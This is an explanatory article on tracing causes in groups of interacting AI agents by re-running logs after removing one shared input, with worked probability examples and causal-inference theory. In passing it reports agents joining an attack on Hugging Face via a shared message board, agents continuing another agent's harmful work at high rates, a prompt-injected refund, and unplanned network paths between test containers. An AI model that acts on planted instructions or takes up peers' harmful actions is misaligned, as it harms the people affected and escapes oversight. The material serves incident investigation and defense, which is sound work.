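# Re-running interacting AI agents after one shared input is removed

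## Agents that read each other's messages, and the test of removing one input

A removal replay tests what caused an event in a group of AI agents that read each other's messages. An investigator takes the record of a finished run, removes one thing that the agents read, and lets the agents act again without it. If the event then happens much less often than in re-runs with nothing removed, the missing item helped to cause it. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes the procedure as rewinding, editing and re-running, and traces it to the "method of difference" of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who compared cases that agree in everything except one circumstance. Investigators now have real cases to apply it to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*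 (2026) that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Agents, shared inputs and logs

An agent here is a language model run in a loop. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The model's context is everything available for it to read at a given step: the instructions, the task, its own earlier output, results from tools, and any messages or files it has opened. Anything one agent passes to another must arrive through that context.

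A language model samples each word from a probability distribution over possible next words, so a second run from the same context can produce different output.

One agent's output becomes another's input when it enters the second agent's context. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, illustrates this with an invented factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The planning agent receives the error twice, once in the forecast and once in the confirmation that materials are on their way. Deleting the forecast from its context would leave the error in the confirmation.

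In the factory, each agent hands its work to the next. Often, agents instead have a shared input, meaning content that more than one of them can read, such as a post on a message board, a file or a memory entry. The sharing may be unplanned. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 deployments of public software for testing agents, in which each test run is supposed to be independent. With the default settings of one program, mini-SWE-agent, two separate containers (sealed-off software environments) joined the same network, and the researchers could read in one container a file that they had served from the other. The same attempt failed with another program, Harbor, which gave each run its own network. The researchers supplied the address themselves and ran no model, so they showed that a path existed but not whether an agent would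 find it. The path is still a warning to anyone tracing influence between agents that the design documents may not list every shared input.

The log records, in order, what each agent read, wrote and did during one run. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including prompts, web pages and other outside content, the model's written reasoning, and its actions, with timestamps and identifiers. To re-create an incident, investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. When there are several agents, recording what each one read matters as much as recording what it wrote, because a post that no agent opened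 cannot have influenced any of them.

### An example with four agents

Four agents, A, B, C and D, work on a computer system that is short of disk space. A post, M, on their shared board proposes deleting a database to free space. Agents A and B each read M, and each may then repeat the proposal in its own post. Neither one's choice depends on the other's. Agent C reads the whole board and may delete the database. Agent D never opens the board.

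| Agent | What it reads | What it may do | How likely that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Post M | Repeat the proposal | 0.8 if M is there, 0.1 if not |
| B | Post M | Repeat the proposal | 0.8 if M is there, 0.1 if not |
| C | The whole board | Delete the database | 0.9 if any post proposes it, 0.05 if none does |
| D | Nothing on the board | Its own work | Unaffected by the board |

In the log, A and B repeated the proposal and C deleted the database. Did M cause the deletion, or would the agents have deleted the database without M?

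The smaller numbers in the table make this a real question. Because the disk is full, A or B may think of deleting something without a post to prompt them, and C may delete the database although nobody has proposed it. The example stipulates all these probabilities. An investigator of a real incident has the log but no such table, and has to run the agents again to learn anything about what they do without M.

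### Contagion and common cause

When several agents do the same thing, the explanation may be contagion or a common cause. In contagion, one agent takes up a behavior because of what another agent wrote or did. A common cause is a factor, such as the same model or the same task, that leads several agents to the same behavior without any of them passing it on. If A proposed the deletion because it had read M, that was contagion. If the full disk would have led A to propose the deletion even without M, the full disk was a common cause.

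There is good evidence that agents can be far more likely to continue a harmful course of action than to start one. Wu and colleagues tested models in 20 scenarios, each offering a safe action and a prohibited one. On ordinary tasks, the four model configurations in their main comparison took the prohibited action in 0 to 5 percent of cases. When the researchers instead put a fragment of another agent's harmful work in the context and told the model to continue, the rate rose to 40 to 95 percent. Directly requesting the same harmful act produced rates 5 to 45 percentage points lower than the inherited work did, so the harmful goal alone does not explain the rise. However, the fragments were artificial, since a model with weakened refusals wrote them and the researchers inserted them as the recipient's own preceding history, which probably influences a model more than a stranger's post on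 a board would.

Whether an agent adopts a claim can also depend on how many others endorse it. Research on human networks distinguishes simple contagion, where one contact is enough, from complex contagion, where people need to hear the same thing from several others. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments measuring how likely an agent is to adopt a claim given how many of its peers endorse it. In those experiments, beliefs spread further through clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other, than through random ones, which is a sign of complex contagion. Where contagion is complex, the influence of one post depends on the other posts on the board.

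Common causes are at least as well documented, and they can make agents' answers so similar that an observer who saw only the answers could easily conclude that the agents had copied one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the errors that separate runs made on the same forecasting questions when they did not communicate. For runs of the same model, the errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and ten such agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models lowered the correlation only to about 0.40, which made ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

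Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tests whether the agents' posts become more similar to the posts they comment on. On average, their later posts were no closer in meaning to those posts than a random baseline would predict. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to timing, as when two agents both write about the same breaking news.

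Statisticians faced this problem in studies of people long before it arose with AI agents. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian may jump because Joey's example inspired him. They may be friends because both like thrills, and that is why both jump. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Someone who sees only that both friends jumped cannot tell which explanation is right.

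Shalizi and Thomas show that more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose that Ian and Joey are friends, and that an unrecorded trait affects both who befriends whom and how people behave. Joey's behavior yesterday is a clue to his trait. Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's, which helps predict what Ian does today. Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's present behavior even if Joey has no influence on him. To separate the two explanations, an analyst has to measure the relevant trait or make strong assumptions about the form the influence takes. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds a related difficulty, environmental confounding, in which people with ties to each other also tend to share surroundings that can affect them both.

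A good log holds the whole context from which each agent worked, which removes some of the guesswork involved in studying people. But the log of the example contains no version of A that had the same context without M, which is the version needed to answer the question. Agent D is a poor substitute because the reason it stayed off the board, perhaps a different task, may also make it less likely to think of deleting anything. The order of events does not settle the question either, because A's post comes after M under both explanations. Even a line in A's written reasoning that approves of M's proposal would not be proof. Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its output, and even an accurate line would not show what A would have done without M.

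Intervention distinguishes between the explanations. Holding Joey back will tend to keep Ian on the bridge if Ian is following Joey's example, but not if the bridge is collapsing. Researchers can often run this experiment on agents, although Shalizi and Thomas remark that it can seldom be run on people.

### Reading a log, replaying it, and taking something out

Investigators read the record first to decide what to test. *Why did my model do that?*, an Alignment Forum post about diagnosing puzzling model behavior, recommends forming hypotheses from the model's written reasoning, then checking them by changing the prompt or the environment. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives an example of how reading alone can mislead. A customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund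 and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund appears to be at fault, but it only carried out a decision from the step before. Language models have also been poor at identifying the step at fault from such records. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14 percent on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be working from a record that doesn't show what would have happened if a step had been different.

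Replaying a log unchanged means repeating the recorded actions in order, using the models' recorded outputs instead of generating new ones. This should reproduce the original run. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, repeats every recorded action and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original before the experimenter changes anything. This check confirms that the investigator has rebuilt the situation the agents were in, but it does not identify causes. Rebuilding the situation is harder when the agents' tools interact with outside systems. Shah's method, for example, uses imitations in place of real tools that have side effects.

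In a removal replay, the investigator restores the state from just before any agent read the input, removes the input, and has the affected agents produce new output instead of reusing the recording. Because that output is partly random, C may leave the database alone because M is gone, or by chance, as it sometimes would with M still on the board. The investigator therefore also needs control replays, in which the same agents start from the same point and produce new output with nothing removed. The evidence is the difference in how often the deletion happens between the two sets of replays.

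Control replays are still needed at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks its most likely next word. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an experiment with agents playing a hidden-role game, includes a control replay at every point of comparison because its model, deepseek-chat, can answer the same prompt differently even at that setting. Shah attributes such variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to shared servers processing requests in batches. A model run on the investigator's own machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, produced identical output each time.

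*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal as a test for the steps of an agent's own run, because cutting out a step puts the system in a condition unlike those it normally works in, and favors resampling the step instead. This objection is weaker for removing a post, since a board without M is an ordinary thing for an agent to read. The objection becomes somewhat stronger if other posts on the board still answer or quote the missing one, and in the example two of them repeat its proposal. The investigator must also decide what to do with the posts that A and B wrote after reading M, because an input can have almost no direct effect on an agent when the other agents' messages are kept as recorded, but a large total effect when every agent it reached is rerun.

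## Why the other agents' recorded messages cannot be kept

The test of post M that needs the least compute is to remove M from the board, leave the rest of the log unchanged, and rerun only agent C, since no other agent deleted anything. In the example, this test would show that M made no difference, although M raised the chance of the deletion by 69 percentage points. The test misses this effect because A and B proposed the deletion in posts they wrote after reading M, and those posts are still on the board.

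### Each message as a function of inputs and chance

A structural causal model shows where the test goes wrong. Such a model writes each event as a function of the things that directly influence it and a random draw of its own. Let m be 1 if post M is on the board and 0 if it is not. Let a and b be 1 if agents A and B propose the deletion, and let c be 1 if C deletes the database. Then:

```
a = f_A(m, u_A)
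b = f_B(m, u_B)
c = f_C(m, a, b, u_C)
```

The independent draws u_A, u_B and u_C represent the randomness in each model's choice of words. One function that fits A's row in the example treats u_A as a random number between 0 and 1. A proposes the deletion if u_A is below 0.8 when M is present, or below 0.1 when M is absent. C's thresholds are 0.9 if any of m, a and b is 1, and 0.05 if all three are 0. Agent D needs no equation here because its function does not depend on anything on the board.

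Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, separates two things that the "effect" of M on C could mean. For the total effect, an experimenter changes the cause and lets everything downstream respond:

```
total effect = P(c = 1 if m = 1) - P(c = 1 if m = 0),   with a and b following from m
```

For the direct effect, the experimenter changes the cause but holds everything between the cause and the outcome fixed. In the log, a and b are both 1, so:

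```
direct effect = P(f_C(1, 1, 1, u_C) = 1) - P(f_C(0, 1, 1, u_C) = 1)
```

A replay that keeps the recorded posts of A and B measures the direct effect, whatever the investigator meant to measure.

### One stale copy is enough

| What the investigator takes out | Agents that act anew | Chance that some post proposes deletion | Chance that C deletes | Apparent effect of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
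| Nothing (control) | A, B, C | 1 | 0.90 | |
| M | C | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| M | A, C | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| M | A, B, C | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| M and the posts of A and B | C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

If an investigator re-runs only C, it finds two posts proposing the deletion and acts on them with probability 0.9, as in the control. Re-running A as well does not change that probability. Without M, A proposes the deletion only one time in ten, but the post B wrote after reading M is still in the record, and one such post is enough for C to act on. If ten agents had read M and repeated it, the investigator could re-run nine of them and still measure no effect from removing M.

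The result changes only when A and B are both re-run. The chance that at least one of them proposes the deletion is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. C deletes the database with probability 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.05, or about 0.21. Subtracting this from 0.9 gives a total effect of 0.69. Of the 0.21 that remains without M, 0.17 comes from runs in which A or B proposes the deletion, and 0.04 from runs in which C deletes the database with no proposal on the board.

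Deleting the replies along with M gives an effect of 0.85, which is too high because it assumes that A and B would have stayed silent without M. Either might have proposed deleting the database anyway. This matters more as the group grows. With ten readers like A and B instead of two, at least one post would propose the deletion in 65 percent of runs without M, C would delete the database in 60 percent, and the total effect of M would be only 0.30.

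Re-running everything downstream of a change is already an accepted rule for a single agent. *CausalFlow* (2026), which finds and repairs the step where an agent's run went wrong, replaces one step and re-executes all the later ones, since each may depend on earlier steps. When agents exchange messages, one agent's steps may depend in the same way on another agent's earlier steps.

A language model's predictions of how the other agents would have reacted may be a poor substitute for running them. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested a version of this idea on teams of agents working on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft. They removed agents from the teams, ran the remaining agents, and compared the results with a judge model's predictions. The predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the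 reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The error rate could well be lower for posts, since removing a post is a smaller change than removing a whole agent.

With real models, too, the two kinds of test can give very different answers. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. They counted how often players switched their action from one round to the next. Players running on the model Granite 3.3 8B switched 92 percent of the time without messages and 18 percent with them. The researchers also took recorded games, deleted only the partner's latest message from the prompt, and computed the expected switching rate with the history unchanged. For Granite, the deletion changed that rate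 by less than one percentage point.

The comparison doesn't match the example exactly, because the games without messages lack all the messages and the edited prompts lack only one. Lorè and colleagues think Granite's large effect probably depends on earlier messages, the agents' own past statements or the accumulated interaction, all of which stay in place when the history is fixed. The fixed-history test alone would have led to the conclusion that messages hardly matter to Granite.

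### When the direct effect is the right quantity

Sometimes the investigator wants to know whether M itself persuaded C, not what deleting M would have changed. An engineer might ask this before building a filter that hides posts like M from C but not from the other agents. Pearl gives a legal parallel, a hiring-discrimination case in which a US court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the applicant been of another race or sex and everything else been the same. Sex may also affect hiring through applicants' qualifications, but the lawsuit is not about that effect. The direct effect also generalizes better to other groups. For example, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevent some thrombosis by preventing pregnancies, so its total effect, unlike its direct effect, depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant.

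The investigator still has to choose the values at which to hold the other agents' posts. The direct effect of M on C is 0 with both replies on the board, as in the log, and 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 with both absent. M therefore made no difference to C given what A and B had written, but it could have persuaded C by itself. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing if the experimenter holds aspirin at the untreated level, which is none, but it works if the experimenter prescribes aspirin. Pearl calls the first a natural direct effect and the second a controlled direct effect.

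Pearl notes that natural direct effects are hard to measure in people, because the same person must be tested with and without the treatment. They are easier to measure in agents, because the log already contains what A and B wrote with M present, and the investigator can show C exactly those posts again.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses replays of this kind to check whether one agent's statement rests on earlier statements by others. The method re-runs only the agent that made the statement and keeps its role, task, model and all other context fixed. Since an earlier agent may have expressed the same claim in other words, another version of the replay removes everything the earlier agents contributed, so no restatement of the claim remains. However, this version shows how the agent behaves without any contributions from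 the others, rather than with the contributions they would have made without the claim.

### What each cut shows about contagion

Removing M tests whether M influenced the agents, but not whether A and B influenced each other, because M is a common cause of both their posts. Suppose M is on the board in half of a large set of runs, and neither agent reads the other's post. B still proposes the deletion in 72 percent of the runs in which A does, but in only 23 percent of the others. Removing M makes both posts rarer, as it would whether or not A and B influenced each other.

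To test for that influence, the investigator has to keep M and cut the link between the agents, for instance by hiding A's post from B. In the example, B still proposes the deletion with probability 0.8, so the agents agreed because of M.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, cut the links between agents on a large scale. For each of 13 models, thousands of agents took turns choosing songs to read from the same list of 48 and deciding which to recommend. In one "world" per model, the agents knew nothing of each other's choices. In 16 others, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. The songs, the model and the procedure for assigning personas were the same across these worlds, so removing the links left the common causes in place.

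Without the links, two random halves of the agents gave the songs nearly the same shares of recommendations, but with them, parallel worlds favored different songs. For all 13 models, when the list put the most recommended songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. This pattern helps distinguish contagion from a common cause, because a common cause pushes every run toward the same result, whereas contagion can make agents agree within a run while separate runs favor different results. However, the agents passed on only counts, and arguments in a post could spread differently.

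Isolating agents can also remove the effects of the work they do while interacting, not just their influence on one another. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of one model private briefs on a budget question and either let them talk for 30 rounds or kept them silent. They measured how far each copy's answers to a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, changed. Summed over five traits, the answers moved about 0.9 points further in the groups that talked than in the silent groups, in both scenarios tested. But the answers of agents that spent the same number of steps writing alone also moved about 0.7 points further than those of the silent agents. The difference of about 0.2 between talking and writing alone was too small to rule out chance. Roughly three quarters of the apparent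 influence in the first comparison therefore also appeared without interaction. Unless an investigator gives isolated agents comparable work, the measured influence will include the effects of that work.

### Agent-specific effects

An investigator may also want to know how much of an effect passed through one agent. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for this and illustrates it with the treatment of sepsis. An AI system recommends a treatment in each round, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient died and a different first recommendation would probably have saved them. That recommendation may have been for a better treatment, or it may have been one the clinician would have overridden, with better results.

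The definition compares three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and from then on both the AI and the clinician respond to whatever happens.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and events go as recorded.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation and repeats its recorded later actions, but the clinician takes the actions from version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the chance of survival in version 3 minus that in version 2. More generally, for any chosen set of agents N,

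```
effect through N = P(outcome | agents in N act as in version 1, all others as in version 2)
                   - P(outcome | everyone acts as in version 2)
```

where the original action stays in place in both terms. Why go to the trouble of version 1? An older measure, the path-specific effect, can hold the AI's later recommendations at their recorded values and let the clinician respond to those. This is the stale-copy problem again, because the clinician reacts to recommendations that the AI might no longer have made. In version 1 everyone responds to everyone else, and only afterwards does the investigator take the clinician's actions from it.

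Computing the measure for a recorded run requires an assumption about chance. In the function given earlier, A proposes the deletion when u_A is below 0.8 with M and below 0.1 without it. Another function could keep the same rule with M but have A propose the deletion without M when u_A is above 0.9. Both give probabilities of 0.8 with M and 0.1 without it. If A proposed the deletion in a run with M on the board, u_A was below 0.8. The chance that A would also have proposed it without M is then one in eight under the first function and zero under the second. An investigator cannot distinguish these functions from the rates alone, however many runs they collect with and without M.

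Triantafyllou and colleagues rule out the second kind of function by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values are ordered and, for any fixed inputs, a higher noise draw never produces a lower value. They prove that this assumption is enough to compute the effect, and that any system of the kind they study has a monotonic version with the same observable probabilities, so observing the system can never refute the assumption.

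Researchers tested how much the estimates depend on correct assumptions about the agents' behavior and the order of their actions. They used a simulation in which six agents move through a network and try to spread out evenly. From 500 failed runs, they selected 854 alternative actions that would probably have led to success. Small errors in the agents' assumed behavior, up to 0.05 in the probability of a random move, had little effect on the estimates. Assuming the wrong order of actions could distort them considerably.

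The analysis of the sepsis simulation used 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly often (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40 percent of the AI's actions in this set had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the apparent benefit of a different recommendation therefore came from the clinician's response to it. When the clinician never overrode the AI, the clinician-specific effect correctly fell to zero, but the path-specific measure was still positive. The simulated agents choose from a short list of treatments, and nobody has shown that the monotonicity assumption is reasonable for agents that write free text.

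Effects through separate agents do not simply add up to their joint effect. A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), examined 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulation. The effects through the AI and through the clinician, measured separately, added up to a total that differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent. The same problem arises in the four-agent example, where C reads M directly and also reads A's and B's responses to it. If only one of these routes is blocked, C still deletes with probability 0.9, so each route seems to have no effect, although together they have an effect of 0.69.

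The follow-up measures one of the parts from the altered run instead of the recorded one, so that the parts add up to the total effect. In one failed treatment, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have raised the chance of success by 0.82. Of this, 0.374 would have come through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

This way of dividing an effect among agents suits a message board less well than a hospital. In another experiment in the follow-up, a language model planned the work of two agents that moved objects around a grid. When the researchers made one of the two agents pick up a different object, the planner changed its instructions, but the planner's share of the effect was zero because it could not move anything itself. By the same rule, A and B would get no share of the deletion, since only C touched the database.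 The measure identifies the agents whose actions passed an effect on to the environment, and these may not be the agents that spread the idea.

### Interference between units

Statisticians call the underlying problem interference, which occurs when what happens to one unit in a study changes another unit's outcome. The standard example is vaccination, because vaccinating one person also protects the people they would have infected. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, dates the start of serious work on the problem to Hudgens and Halloran (2008). The usual comparison between treated and untreated units assumes that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, which is false under interference.

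In the example, a one-unit comparison would hide M from C alone and compare its behavior with that of a C that sees M. A and B still read M, and at least one of them repeats it in 96 percent of runs, so the "untreated" C usually receives the treatment through them. It therefore deletes the database with probability 0.87 instead of 0.90, and M appears to have an effect of 0.03. Only a comparison between whole groups, one with M and one without it, gives the full effect of 0.69.

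The term "direct effect" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) points out that writers on interference often use it for the effect of a unit's own treatment on that unit, and "indirect effect" for the effect of other units' treatment on it. In that sense, the direct effect of M on C is the 0.03 just given, because A and B keep their access to M but can write new posts. In Pearl's sense, which holds their recorded posts fixed, the direct effect is 0.

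Interference also changes what counts as one observation. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed sequences of agent actions in pairs of test runs. A delayed write from the first run changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs when the runs shared storage, and in none when each run had its own. They recommend counting connected runs as one unit unless the evaluator blocks or models the connection. Zheng and colleagues likewise treat each population of eight interacting agents as a single observation. By that reasoning, the roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July 2026 count as one observation, to the extent that the board connected them.

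## Finding and re-running the affected agents

To measure the total effect of post M, an investigator has to find everything that M could have influenced, directly or through other agents, and have the agents produce it again. Everything else can stay as recorded. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the removal: delete M, blank it, or put a neutral post of the same length in its place.
2. Build a graph from the log that shows what each agent had read before it wrote each message.
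3. Mark everything that can be reached from M by following the graph forward, including quotations, summaries and the agents' stored memories.
4. Restore the board, the files and the agents' contexts to their state just before the first affected read, with the removal made.
5. Run the affected agents in order, giving each one the new messages of the agents before it instead of the recorded ones.
6. Before each agent acts, compare its input with the recorded input. If the two are identical byte for byte, use the recorded output and follow that path no further.

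In the four-agent example, the graph leads from M to A, B and C, and from the posts of A and B to C. A and B therefore run again first, without M, and C then reads the board with whatever they have just posted. D never opened the board, so it keeps its recorded output.

### What to put in the message's place

Deleting M can change more than M's content. If the board numbers its posts, every later post's number drops by one, which changes the input of every later reader even if M influenced no one. A blank entry keeps the numbering, but an agent may react to the blank, perhaps by asking the author what happened. A neutral post of the same length as M keeps the numbering too, and if an agent reads only the last few thousand words of the board, it still sees the same other posts. But a neutral post has its own content, so it makes sense to try several and see whether the result depends on which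 one the agents read.

M can also be replaced with a different post that its author might have written. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such alternatives to measure what each message was worth to a team of agents. They have the same agent write several messages from the same context, and continue the run from each. They also prove that substituting an empty message shifts what later agents read, which biases their measure, and that more runs do not reduce this bias.

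Deleting M measures the effect of its presence, while replacing it with a sampled alternative measures its effect compared with the author's usual posts. Suppose half of the author's possible posts would have proposed deleting the database and the other half would have had no influence. M then raises the chance of the database being deleted by 0.34 compared with those posts, and by 0.69 compared with no post. Someone deciding whether a filter should have blocked M needs the second number, because a filter would have removed M without replacing it.

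If only part of a text is suspect, the investigator can remove just that part. *AgentSentry* (2026) defends against instructions planted in content that agents read. It re-runs a step with the original content and with a sanitized version, then compares the actions the agent proposes.

### Tracing what each agent read

The graph needs a node for every post, file, memory entry and tool result, and a link for every time an agent read or wrote one. *AgentReplay* (2026), a system that replays recorded runs to test the servers behind AI agents, takes these links from the software that ran the agents instead of inferring them from timestamps. Timestamps would mislead because an agent that posted five minutes after M may never have read it, and an agent that posted the next day may have carried M's proposal in its memory.

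Some logs are only a flat list of messages. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out from such a list which step used which earlier output. Using the resulting graph, the method found the step at fault in 29 percent of the hand-built cases in the Who&When benchmark and 52 percent of the automatically generated ones. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the links, but a removal replay needs a nearly complete graph, because a single copy of M missing from the graph can hide M's whole effect.

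The graph should also represent each post separately. If it treats the board as a single object, every agent that opened the board will count as a reader of M.

Within a single agent, it is hard to be so precise. A language model processes its whole context whenever it writes, so anything the agent writes after reading M may depend on M. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, prove that only what the agent produced before that point is certain to be free of M, unless there is some way to trace outputs to particular words in the context. If an agent took T steps and first read M at step τ, it has to repeat

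```
T - τ + 1
```

of them. An agent that read M at the 41st of 50 steps has to repeat ten.

Yao and colleagues work on making a single agent forget something it has read, which calls for nearly the same procedure. Their experiments show that marking only the stored memory record of the information is not enough. In three sets of test sessions, deleting that record made no difference. The agent still revealed the information in 86 to 100 percent of sessions, because its answers, summaries and plans also contained it.

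Searching for the original wording would not have solved the problem. In another test, a user had withdrawn an objection to one of two similar providers. Agents that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the objection but left the agent's own later notes, the agent avoided the provider 80 percent of the time and never mentioned why. The main experiments used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models also write summaries, though, and a paraphrase of M in a summary can pass on its proposal as well as a quotation can.

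### Restoring the starting point

The investigator can load the starting state from a saved snapshot or rebuild it from the log. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds it with a system called SymTrace. SymTrace restarts the whole group of agents and, whenever an agent calls a model or a tool, returns the recorded answer instead of making the call. Before returning an answer, it checks that the request matches the recorded one, and it stops at the first mismatch. From the chosen point on, the agents call models and tools live. In tests on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems, every step that SymTrace rebuilt matched the original.

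A replay is guaranteed to match the original run only if it uses the same code, settings and initial state, and the software around the models behaves identically when it receives identical answers. The log must also contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. If the replay reuses the original random draws, it must restore the random number generators too.

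After M is removed, the model has to process everything that came after it again. Servers that run language models keep a cache of the computations for text the model has already processed, to avoid repeating them. Deleting only M's portion of this cache is not enough, because the model computed the later portions with M in its context. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the agent still revealed the information in up to 93 percent of sessions.

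Some tools already record enough to repeat an agent's run exactly. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which routes an agent's network traffic through a proxy, stores every request and response, and replays the run with no network access. It reproduced the original in all 250 test replays, and the median step took 98.3 percent less time. If the agent calls its model over the network, the stored requests contain everything the model read, but they may not show where that text came from. For example, text from a file that two agents share on one disk can enter a prompt without having crossed the network before.

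### Why unchanged agents keep their recorded output

The comparison in the last step determines how far a replay spreads:

```
if new input = recorded input:   use the recorded output
otherwise:                       run the agent and use its new output
```

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that can apply this rule automatically. ActiveGraph computes a fingerprint of each complete request to a model, covering the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. If the log has a response with the same fingerprint, ActiveGraph reuses that response. If someone has edited the prompt, the fingerprint changes and ActiveGraph calls the model again.

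A and B had read M, so reusing their recorded output is a mistake. D's input is the same with or without M, which means M could not have affected what D did and D's recorded output can be reused.

Running D again as a precaution would do harm, because factors unrelated to M would probably change its output. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with the same settings and at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. The websites the agents used may have caused some of that variation, but a replay that calls live services has the same problem.

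Suppose that 20 agents never see the board, and that each has a 10 percent chance of acting differently when run again. If the investigator re-runs them all, an average replay will show two agents that seem to have changed because M is gone. Agents that read those two agents' messages may then change as well, so the chance differences would spread just as M's influence would. Control replays would contain just as many chance differences, so comparing enough replays with and without M would still give the right total effect. But the comparison would need more replays, and no single replay would show how M's influence had spread.

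Control replays need an exception to the rule. Nothing is removed in them, so every input would match the log and the replay would repeat the original run. So in control replays too, the investigator re-runs the agents that read M and applies the rule to the agents that act after them.

### Selective re-execution in computer security

Security researchers worked out much of this procedure to undo break-ins. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents RETRO, a system that repairs a computer after an intruder has changed it. During normal use, RETRO records which programs read or wrote which files. After a break-in, it replaces the intruder's action with a harmless one, for example by changing an unwanted file write to a write of zero bytes. It then re-runs only the actions that depended on the intruder's action.

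RETRO also checks whether each later action's input has changed. In the paper's main example, an intruder, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file. Later, Alice logs in, and the login program reads the same file. RETRO removes Eve's account and re-executes only the function that looks up Alice's entry. The entry is the same as before, so RETRO does not need to re-execute the rest of Alice's session.

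How much this check saves depends on the attack:

| Attack | Processes repaired with the check | Processes repaired without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder changes the administrator's password | 1 | 430 |
| Intruder erases traces from the system logs | 59 | 60 |
| Eve adds an account, a backdoor and a malicious program | 58 | 513 |
| Intruder replaces the login program | 530 | 530 |

When the intruder had replaced the login program, every later login depended on the attack, so the check saved no work. In a separate test, RETRO undid a small change to a log file in 4.7 seconds, although its records also covered a Linux kernel build that had taken several minutes. RETRO has to record constantly, which slowed programs by 35 to 127 percent and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day.

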